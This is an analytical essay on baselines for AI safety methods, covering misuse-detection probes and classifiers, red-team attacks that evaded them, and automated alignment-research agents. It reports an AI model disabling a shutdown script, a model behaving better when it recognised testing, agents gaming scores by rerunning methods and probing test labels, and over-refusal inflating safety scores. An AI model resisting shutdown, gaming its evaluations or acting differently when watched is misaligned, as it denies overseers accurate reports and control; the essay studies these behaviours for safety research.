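The plain linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99% of the long attacks. A harmful passage of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the average. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%, presumably because the small weights on all the harmless tokens add up.

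Another baseline kept the trained linear probe but replaced the average with a running one,

mₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the probe's score for token t, and used the highest value of m anywhere in the prompt. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so the probe's direction had been good enough and the averaging was at fault. However, it also flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts. A long prompt gives a detector many chances to produce a high score by accident.

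The design that Kramár and colleagues selected lies between these two. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t.

Here vⱼ is the score for token j and aⱼ is its attention weight. A short harmful passage can dominate its own window no matter how long the rest of the prompt is.

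The overall error in the table combines the errors on nine test sets. A false alarm on an everyday prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
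| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The simplest method did worse here on long prompts, which the usual detection benchmarks leave out. Training on long prompts gave the lowest error of any probe but took 22 times as much compute. The new design got most of the improvement without the extra compute.

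In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have slightly lower overall errors than every probe, though the error bars are wide. They nonetheless claim in one figure caption that their probes perform better than language models. The stronger argument for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It also works well in a cascade, where it decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap here too.

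Kramár and colleagues' results also include an under-tuned baseline. On a set of public classification tasks, their own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues' study reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues explain that they had tuned their training set-up for much larger probes. Their best designs scored about 0.975, an improvement of 0.16 over their own linear probe and 0.03 over logistic regression. They used logistic regression as the baseline for these tasks, but the linear probes in the Gemini comparison were probably under-tuned too.

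No detector was secure against determined attackers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Google still drew on this work to put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. A probe can be worth running even if it misses many attacks, because it takes so little compute and other safeguards remain.

### Anthropic's classifiers

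Anthropic started with the more expensive method. Its first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they added 23.7% to compute costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether the main model's own activations could do the job of a separate classifier, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half about biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. A probe with the running average that Google later tested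 did better than a classifier that used 2% as much. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer worked about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much.

A production system needs very few false alarms, so the evaluation measured the area under the ROC curve only between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the lowest rates more weight.

They also tried cascades, whose cost for harmless traffic is

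total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% of the main model's compute and passes 5% of requests to a classifier as large as the main model, the total is 5.1%. In the experiments, cascades cut the cost more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. The costs are only illustrative, since Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret, and nobody had attacked these detectors directly.

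In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a production system and had people attack it. A linear probe monitors every conversation as Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the conversation, and the system combines both scores with nearly equal weights. The two detectors tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than alone.

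This probe is cheap to run but took some work to train. It reads the activations of every layer, and its score zₜ is an average over the last 16 tokens. The training labels apply to whole conversations, so with an ordinary loss the probe would learn to suspect the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns harmful. The researchers therefore weighted the cross-entropy loss at each token:

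loss = Σₜ wₜ × cross-entropy(y, σ(zₜ)), with wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ).

Tokens that the probe already scores as harmless get almost no weight, while confident false alarms get a lot. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe missed more when the weighting, the averaging or some of the layers were left out. The full probe almost matched the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

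The table compares four generations of the system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute, first system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
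| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reported 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the second system. Much of it came from using a cascade, newer models and more efficient code before the probe was introduced. The last factor of eight came from replacing the small first-stage classifier with a probe, which passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4.

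The size of the reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and describes it as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the first system in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the final system.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. At the previous cascade's rate, they would have found about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities. The difference is too small to show that the probe made the system harder to break, but there is also no sign that the eightfold saving made it easier to break.

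### An SAE detector at Rakuten

SAE probes have done better in at least one commercial system. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire and its customer, describes a detector that looks for personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and the test data are private.

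The detector labels each token using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes lost much less accuracy than probes on raw activations when going from synthetic to real messages. Smith and colleagues found the opposite for harmful intent. SAE probes also beat attention probes, even after an extensive search over the attention probes' settings.

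Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference. The shift from synthetic to real data may be larger than in earlier studies, the SAE had a smaller dictionary, and the task was to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Language may also matter, since SAE probes had no advantage in a test on English alone. The type of classifier could also contribute. The best SAE probe was a random forest and the best raw-activation probe used XGBoost. Both use decision trees, which usually split the data on one number at a time. That suits SAE features better than raw activations, whose individual numbers usually mean little. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, but it was not the best classifier for either kind of probe.

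As a simpler baseline, Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, on the same task. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data and beat them when partial matches counted. The SAE probes were 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1 at similar accuracy, but Goodfire points out that probes on raw activations would save just as much.

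Rakuten deployed the SAE probes anyway. Goodfire argues that a company already running Llama alongside its main model can add a probe for each new rule at almost no cost, whereas a fine-tuned detector needs retraining or a second model. It also argues that people can inspect the features an SAE probe relies on. These are sensible reasons for a company with many rules to enforce, but they are not evidence that the SAE probes detected personal data better than the best simple alternative.

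### DeepMind's change of direction

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They were influenced by their own poor results on harmful intent, which would not have been enough alone, and by other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. Few positive results came with a clear comparison to baselines, which also influenced them. They accepted that any single failure is weak evidence, since nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs best. But they argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines.

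They kept using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour and faulty data sets, and said they might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the core problems. They advised others to study why SAEs fail at practical tasks and to spend less effort on the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) extended this reasoning to the whole field. The team thought its 2024 SAE research had gone much more slowly than necessary because it had measured progress by reconstruction error, and nobody knew how low the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for the eventual goal, such as finding a model organism's hidden aim. It advises researchers to try prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning first, and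 to develop new methods only if those fail.

The team needed no access to activations for one of its examples. While working through a list of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

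Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The result depends on the vector, though. Google DeepMind notes that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the 8% is not a precise estimate of how the model would behave outside a test.

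*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this way of judging research. It argues that interpretability methods have overhead that black-box baselines don't, so these comparisons favor work that improved the metric, which isn't necessarily work that produced understanding. The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a task can test understanding directly, for instance by checking whether an explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing the prompt. The team also acknowledges that the Anthropic group behind the Sonnet 4.5 work explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

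That group used SAE features alongside probes, steering and prefills in its audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers still use the more elaborate tools for audits in 2026. AuditBench, for example, gave its agent SAEs and activation oracles. Running costs matter much less in audits than in misuse detection, where the monitor has to read every conversation.

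## What automated alignment researchers have been scored against

An automated alignment researcher has little reason to try simple methods first, as Google DeepMind advises, unless its score depends on doing so. In two studies from Anthropic's fellows programme, agents did alignment research and were scored on their results. Neither study set a score of zero at the performance of the best simple method, though the first tuned several known methods for comparison.

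### The weak-to-strong study

Wen and colleagues tested the agents on a problem that resembles people supervising a more capable AI. A small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, judges which of two chatbot answers is better and makes many mistakes. The agents had to use its labels to train a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to judge as well as if it had learned from correct labels. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the small model and the larger model trained on correct labels.

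Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- Training on all the weak labels.
- Training only on the labels the weak model was confident about.
- Unsupervised elicitation.
- Critic training, in which the strong model learns to write critiques that help the weak one judge.

The comparison also included a zero-shot prompt that Anthropic had already optimised heavily for its own base models. The best tuned method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

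The agents had a much larger tuning budget than the people did. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112. The agents could also send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues accept that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds and used the luckiest one to train the next generation. Agents also worked out the correct labels for individual test examples by submitting both possible answers and seeing which raised the score.

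The success of one of the agents' simpler methods suggests that the human-tuned baseline was not very strong. The method trains for two passes on the half of the examples the weak model is most confident about, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. It recovered 68% of the gap, about three times as much as the best human-tuned method. Repeated scoring on the test set may have inflated that figure, but probably not threefold. The method is ordinary training in a particular order, so the two researchers might well have found something similar with more time.

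The results on other data were mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code, which was still double the human-tuned baseline. The second method recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. The researchers retuned the settings for each new data set but did not change the methods.

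Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that recovered 78% of the gap in the original setting, well short of the 97% record. They suspect they got too little out of Sonnet 4 by asking it only for a single-letter choice between two answers. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the agents' methods in general, but there is no evidence yet that any of them helps in production.

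### Ten alignment failures and an untrained baseline

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues covers ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and hallucination. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, choose an idea, describe it in a short paper and submit the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could not use benchmark data or any training data that they or a larger model had written.

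The score is the geometric mean of headroom closed over three to five benchmarks, and the baseline is the target model before the agents train it. All five target models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters and had already received ordinary chat training from their developers. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the usable model with the most room to improve. This gives the agents a real problem to fix, but it also makes the baseline easy to beat.

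A method also had to pass a check on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. The check catches only large losses. Instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and each drop passed because the test was too small to distinguish it from noise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner write in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's alignment blog, that the reported methods preserve general capability. They write in the paper that the methods "largely" preserve it, which fits the evidence better.

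On every failure, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing did better than the untrained model in almost all Petri audits, in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the conversation from 1 to 10. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. So the agents found methods that reduce these failures, but these results don't show whether a much simpler method would have reduced them as much.

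### Which plain methods were run

In their main results, Chen and colleagues compare only against the untrained model and the 30 human ideas. They do not report a system prompt as a control for any of the ten failures, or a fixed recipe for ordinary fine-tuning or standard preference optimisation under the same budget.

A system prompt was not eligible for the competition, because a method had to return a trained model, but it might have scored above zero. One of the human proposals cites a result from the paper that introduced the deception benchmark MASK, in which a system prompt asking for honesty raised honesty by about 9 to 12 points. Those gains were on other models, however, and a prompt would have to improve every benchmark in the set to avoid an overall score of zero.

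Standard preference optimisation usually means DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of answers, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻:

loss = −log σ(β log[P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)] − β log[P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)]).

P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a constant. Methods of this kind, known as preference optimisation, were the main training method in 28% of the agents' 1,601 proposals and in 95% of those on power seeking. Some of these may have been close to plain DPO, but Chen and colleagues give no separate score for them. They could probably calculate one without new training, because they had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of every proposal from 1 to 100, and reserved ratings up to 15 for a single standard training step with default settings.

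Chen and colleagues came closest to a plain control in an extra experiment on sycophancy, where they restricted what the agents could use. In two runs, the agents had to use ordinary fine-tuning. In a third, they could add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty keeps the trained model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy. For example, the model can learn to answer a question that includes the user's opinion the way the copy answers it without the opinion. The table gives each run's best score, then that method's results on two of the three benchmarks.

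| What the agents could use | Headroom closed, overall | Feedback benchmark | Advice benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same plus a KL penalty | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The elaborate methods won here, even though the baseline was tuned extensively, with each restricted run also trying at least 150 methods. Ordinary fine-tuning did quite well on the feedback benchmark, which tests whether a model's comments on a text change with the user's opinion of it. But it did almost nothing for the advice benchmark, which is based on people asking whether they were in the wrong, and this greatly lowered its overall score because the results were combined with a geometric mean.

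Each row is a single run, though. In a related experiment on the same task, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' set-up, and the best scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%. They say that results vary more between repeats of the same condition than between conditions. The advantage of unrestricted search over the KL runs could therefore be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues did not test the restricted runs' winners on the unseen benchmark or with Petri.

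The winning sycophancy method trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that activation steering had made less sycophantic. A natural control would be to prompt the copy to be less sycophantic instead, and train on its answers in the same way. Prompting beat steering at controlling text in AxBench, so a prompted copy might also be a better teacher.

Chen and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the training objective matters more than the data, but warn that it covers only one failure and one model. Their deception result suggests the opposite. The agents' best method for deception closed 82% of the headroom using the ordinary next-word loss on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Its ingenuity was all in the examples, which included pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model had to learn to correct false statements without contradicting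 true ones. This is plain fine-tuning by the definition used for unlearning, so plain fine-tuning may be a very strong baseline for deception even if it is a poor one for sycophancy.

### Thirty human ideas and the best of 150

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to describe a training method. The ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented each idea, trained a model with it using three random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The researchers never saw the results and could not revise their ideas.

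The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. This is less bad than it sounds, because an idea that improves every benchmark but one still scores zero. A person who could see the scores and try again, as the agents could, would often fix such a problem on the second attempt.

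The best human idea on deception and the agents' best method both use the ordinary loss to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Both take their training answers from the model itself, but they differ in how they choose and balance the examples. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, which did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. I think the comparison mostly measures how much it helps to be able to try again.

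There is also a selection effect, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Suppose all 150 methods are equally good and each score differs from the true value by independent, normally distributed noise. The expected value of the highest of n such errors, in standard deviations, is

E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below x. For n = 150 this is about 2.6, so the winner looks 2.6 standard deviations better than it is. There were about four human ideas per failure, and the best of four looks only about 1.0 better.

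For example, if an untrained model scores 0.60 on a benchmark with 200 questions, about the average size in the study, and every method has a true score of 0.70, each method closes 25% of the headroom. The standard error of each method's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 0.032, which is 8 percentage points of headroom. The best of 150 methods would therefore appear to close about 46%. Averaging over three such benchmarks would reduce the exaggeration from 21 points to about 12.

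The real effect is probably smaller. All the methods answer the same questions, so their errors are not independent, and some methods are truly better than others. Luck can't explain a lead of 85% to 20%, but it matters much more for a result like the 26% on sycophancy and for deciding which of the top ten methods is best. The unseen benchmark gives a fairer estimate because it played no part in the ranking, but the published human comparison uses the benchmarks on which the agents had been working to improve their scores.

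Chen and colleagues treat the comparison with humans as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. They add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, because people at leading companies may have more resources, time and incentive to develop a good idea.

### Complexity, lucky reruns and a small data set

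The agents' methods became more complex during every run. Later methods also scored higher, so complexity and score were correlated across a whole run. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage, the correlation weakened or even reversed. The extra parts may therefore have contributed little, although this evidence is correlational and doesn't come from removing them. In the weak-to-strong study, complexity rose with the score at first, then levelled off while the score kept improving.

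More training data didn't generally help either. Only for power seeking did the better methods use clearly more examples.

Some of the search for the top-ranked methods may also have been unnecessary. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different points in the ranking. A lower Petri rating is safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
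|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A mid-ranked method did about as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, that such small models may not be able to get much safer in 30 minutes of training, or that the gains may continue too slowly to detect with eight audited methods. The selection effect would also produce this pattern if much of the winner's lead were noise. If a simple method can reach the middle of the ranking, it might provide most of the safety benefit, but nobody has tested that.

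Some agents tried to exploit the noise in the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposals, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One rerun reached the top three of its ranking, but none of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. Banning reruns removes only the most obvious form of this problem, because an agent can also get a new score by making a trivial change to its method.

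An even easier way to score well is to refuse more requests. Without checks for excessive refusal, a model that simply refuses would beat most careful methods. When agents worked on HarmBench alone, methods that failed such a check closed 80% of the headroom, compared with 29% for those that passed. In a longer run on ten safety measures at once, using the 32-billion-parameter model GLM-4, the highest score was 48, but that model refused too many harmless requests. The best score that passed every check was 22.

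The last experiment used a simple method on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some initial training with alignment-relevant data. The agent could only write training data, not change the training method. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data sets. It scored 65% for alignment in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

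This suggests that elaborate alignment training should have to beat the baseline of a small, well-chosen data set. But the agent had optimised for this audit, which measures only ten failures, and Anthropic's production training has to deal with many others. Chen and colleagues also haven't tested whether the improvements from any of their methods survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

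### Tasks that no benchmark can score

Both studies deliberately used problems with a measurable answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that much of alignment research doesn't have one. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, on which experts may reasonably disagree. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because a human reviewer's approval then doesn't show that the work is correct.

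One such task is judging what a test result implies about a model in real use. Nobody can safely put a very capable model in a position to do serious harm and count how often it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and model organisms. No benchmark measures how well these substitutes represent real use.

Another difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a model with a hidden goal 10% of the time. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but may miss it 10% of the time if they share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this problem worse, because copies of the same model share weights and training data and are likely to make related mistakes. Training agents to please reviewers would also leave mainly the errors that reviewers don't notice.

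Even crisp tasks contain judgement calls, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Choosing the baseline for a score is a good example.

Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to evaluate fuzzier work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this general strategy requires predicting how training on easy tasks will carry over to hard ones, where nobody can check the result. The weak-to-strong researchers had correct labels, so they could see that their agents' second method failed on code.

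## Which baselines a reward must include

People have to choose the baselines before an agent starts work, because the agent will optimise whatever number they give it. No published study prescribes a complete set, though some recommend part of one. Thaker and colleagues advise researchers to try prompts and filters when they evaluate unlearning methods that need more compute, and Korznikov and colleagues want every new SAE design compared with partly random ones. The rest of the list below is an inference from the cases. It includes a simple method if that method has matched or beaten an elaborate one at the same task, or has shown that a good score was misleading.

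### Baselines for each task

A detection method should have to beat a tuned linear probe, a prompted language model and a word-count classifier. If it loses to the probe, it extracts no more from the activations than the simplest trained classifier. If it loses to the prompted model, its user may not need the activations. If the word-count classifier comes close, the test is probably too easy to show much about any of them.

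For steering, the obvious baseline to require is an engineered prompt, and newer benchmarks include prompting. *RealControlBench* (2026) compares six steering methods with ordinary prompting and one other baseline that doesn't change the activations. But a prompt is not always the strongest simple method. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the RePS vector that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained beat the prompt by 0.058. LoReFT, trained with the ordinary next-word loss and the same number of tuning runs, scored 0.768 there, 0.012 more than the vector. A reward with prompting as its only baseline would have counted the vector as a success even though LoReFT scored higher.

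For unlearning, the best simple method depends on the material. On TOFU, prompting had no effect, but searching for the fictional authors' names worked very well. On the chemistry questions in WMDP, Thaker and colleagues' input filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%, while RMU left it at 45.8%, presumably because nobody had trained the RMU model to forget chemistry. RMU did much better than the filter on biology and cybersecurity.

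Gradient ascent belongs on the list because researchers such as Lu and colleagues use it as a baseline, but it is a fair one only if its learning rate is carefully tuned. A poorly tuned version is too easy to beat. Even as a forgetting method it has a serious flaw, since *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes it as effective at forgetting but ruinous for ordinary open-ended tasks. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that all its baseline methods are very sensitive to the learning rate, and that a poor choice either removes almost nothing or makes the model useless. That team therefore tuned the rate separately for every model and forget set, looking for the one that left the least overlap with the forgotten answers while the score on retained answers stayed above about 0.8.

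Unlike the other baselines, retraining without the unwanted data serves as the ceiling in the headroom formula. It shows what real forgetting would look like, and nobody expects an unlearning method to beat it.

| Task | Baseline | Case for including it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tuned linear probe | Beat SAE probes at spotting harmful requests | Labelled examples, very little compute |
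| Detection | Prompted language model | Had slightly lower overall error than Google's probes when the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro | One model run per text |
| Detection | Word-count classifier | Came within 0.03 of the best detector in AxBench | Almost nothing |
| Steering | Engineered prompt | Best steering method in AxBench | One request to a language model per concept |
| Steering | Plain fine-tuning | LoReFT beat the RePS vector on a small model | 72 example answers and a short training run per concept |
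| Steering | Difference-in-means | Beat SAE features in AxBench | 144 short examples, under one cent per concept, and no optimisation |
| Unlearning | Prompt or filter | Beat RMU on WMDP chemistry | No training, or one linear layer on a single GPU |
| Unlearning | Plain fine-tuning | Training on wrong answers beat NPO on four data sets | One short run per setting |
| Unlearning | Retuned gradient ascent | Results depend heavily on the learning rate | Several short runs per model and forget set |
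| Unlearning | Retraining, where affordable | Shows how a model without the data behaves | Minutes on TOFU, prohibitive for a large commercial model |
| Auditing | Chat and scaffolded sampling, without activations | Most successful tools in AuditBench | Model runs only |
| Any claim about a mechanism | Random or untrained component | Random SAE directions kept most of the probing score | About 12 GPU-hours for each partly random SAE |
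| Any claim about a mechanism | Text only | Matched or beat a method that describes activations in words | One model run per question |

The auditing row requires baselines in addition to plain chat because plain chat found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of AuditBench runs, while scaffolded text completion found it in 58.0%. A hypothetical activation-based tool that succeeded in 45% of runs would beat plain chat by 9.5 points but trail scaffolded text completion by 13 points.

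The random and text-only controls have a narrower purpose than the other baselines. An agent that claims to have found what a model's features represent should get no credit for that claim if random features support it just as strongly. A method can still be useful if its random version works equally well, for instance because that version performs well with little compute.

### Why one universal baseline fails

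The linear probe is a strong baseline for detection but a weak one for steering. In AxBench (Wu et al.), it averaged 0.940 at detecting concepts and 0.098 at steering towards them, and only one of the 12 methods in the steering comparison did worse. Using the probe as the baseline for every task would be much simpler, but it would give SAE steering a reward of +0.067 for a score of 0.165, on a task where a prompt scores 0.894.

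The reward needs a set of baselines for each task, and the method has to beat the best of them. Prompting alone wouldn't be enough for every task. It scored slightly below the linear probe at detection, it doesn't remove knowledge from a model's weights, and it can't test whether an SAE's features depend on training. Even within unlearning, a prompt and a search for names gave opposite results on the same data set.

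### The reward and the AxBench figures

For a method m and a set B of required baselines, the reward is

R(m) = S(m) − max S(b), over all b in B,

where S is the score on the task's test. A tie earns zero, and anything below the best baseline earns a negative reward.

The choice of B can change the sign of the reward, as Wu and colleagues' averages show. ReFT-r1, the method they introduced with AxBench, scored 0.543 at steering. Its reward is 0.543 − 0.165 = +0.378 against the SAE and 0.543 − 0.894 = −0.351 against prompting. Both figures are correct, but the first would encourage an agent to keep refining a method that a user could replace with a prompt.

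The detection results are closer. Choosing SAE features with labelled data raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the reward is +0.222 if the plain SAE is the baseline. The reward falls to +0.003 against the bag-of-words classifier, which doesn't use the model's internals, and to −0.023 against the linear probe, the best of the required detection baselines.

| Task and method | Score | Baseline | Reward | Headroom closed |
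|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | SAE, 0.165 | +0.378 | 21% |
| Steering, ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | Difference-in-means, 0.239 | +0.304 | 17% |
| Steering, ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | Prompt, 0.894 | −0.351 | −32% |
| Detection, SAE with feature selection | 0.917 | Plain SAE, 0.695 | +0.222 | 73% |
| Detection, SAE with feature selection | 0.917 | Bag-of-words, 0.914 | +0.003 | 3% |
| Detection, SAE with feature selection | 0.917 | Linear probe, 0.940 | −0.023 | −38% |

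The last column uses the headroom formula, with a ceiling of 2 for steering and 1 for detection. Combining tasks with different scales requires a measure like this, but it makes the choice of baseline matter even more. Feature selection closes 73% of the headroom above the plain SAE but scores below a method that takes almost no compute.

These averages also hide a drop in ReFT-r1's reward as the model gets larger. On the smaller Gemma model, its reward against the best required baseline is −0.068 at layer 10 and −0.222 at layer 20. On the larger one it is −0.445 and −0.671, mostly because prompting improves so much with model size. A reward measured on small models can therefore favour methods that fall behind on large ones. Chen and colleagues retested their agents' methods on larger models, but if the reward includes simple baselines, those would need to be rerun there too.

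### When the margin means something

Subtracting a baseline's score is only informative if someone has tried to make that score high. The method and the baseline need the same amount of tuning, and prompts are the baselines researchers most often neglect. The steering methods in AxBench could choose among 14 strengths for each concept, while the prompt got one attempt. A fairer comparison would generate 14 prompts per concept and choose among them using the same five instructions used to choose the strength. Thaker and colleagues likewise used one generic unlearning prompt for all their models on the Harry Potter benchmark, and acknowledge that a prompt written for each model might do better.

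An agent should not tune the baselines that determine its own reward, because it would gain by tuning them badly. Someone else can set the baselines in advance, or a separate agent can tune them and be rewarded for raising their scores. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of about $4 an hour for an agent's API use, running the separate agent for 48 hours would cost about $190 plus GPU time.

The reward also needs an estimate of its noise. The three statistically tied detectors in AxBench have average scores within 0.004 of each other, so a reward of +0.003 over bag-of-words is probably noise. The SAE with feature selection beat bag-of-words in two of the four settings AxBench tested and lost in the other two.

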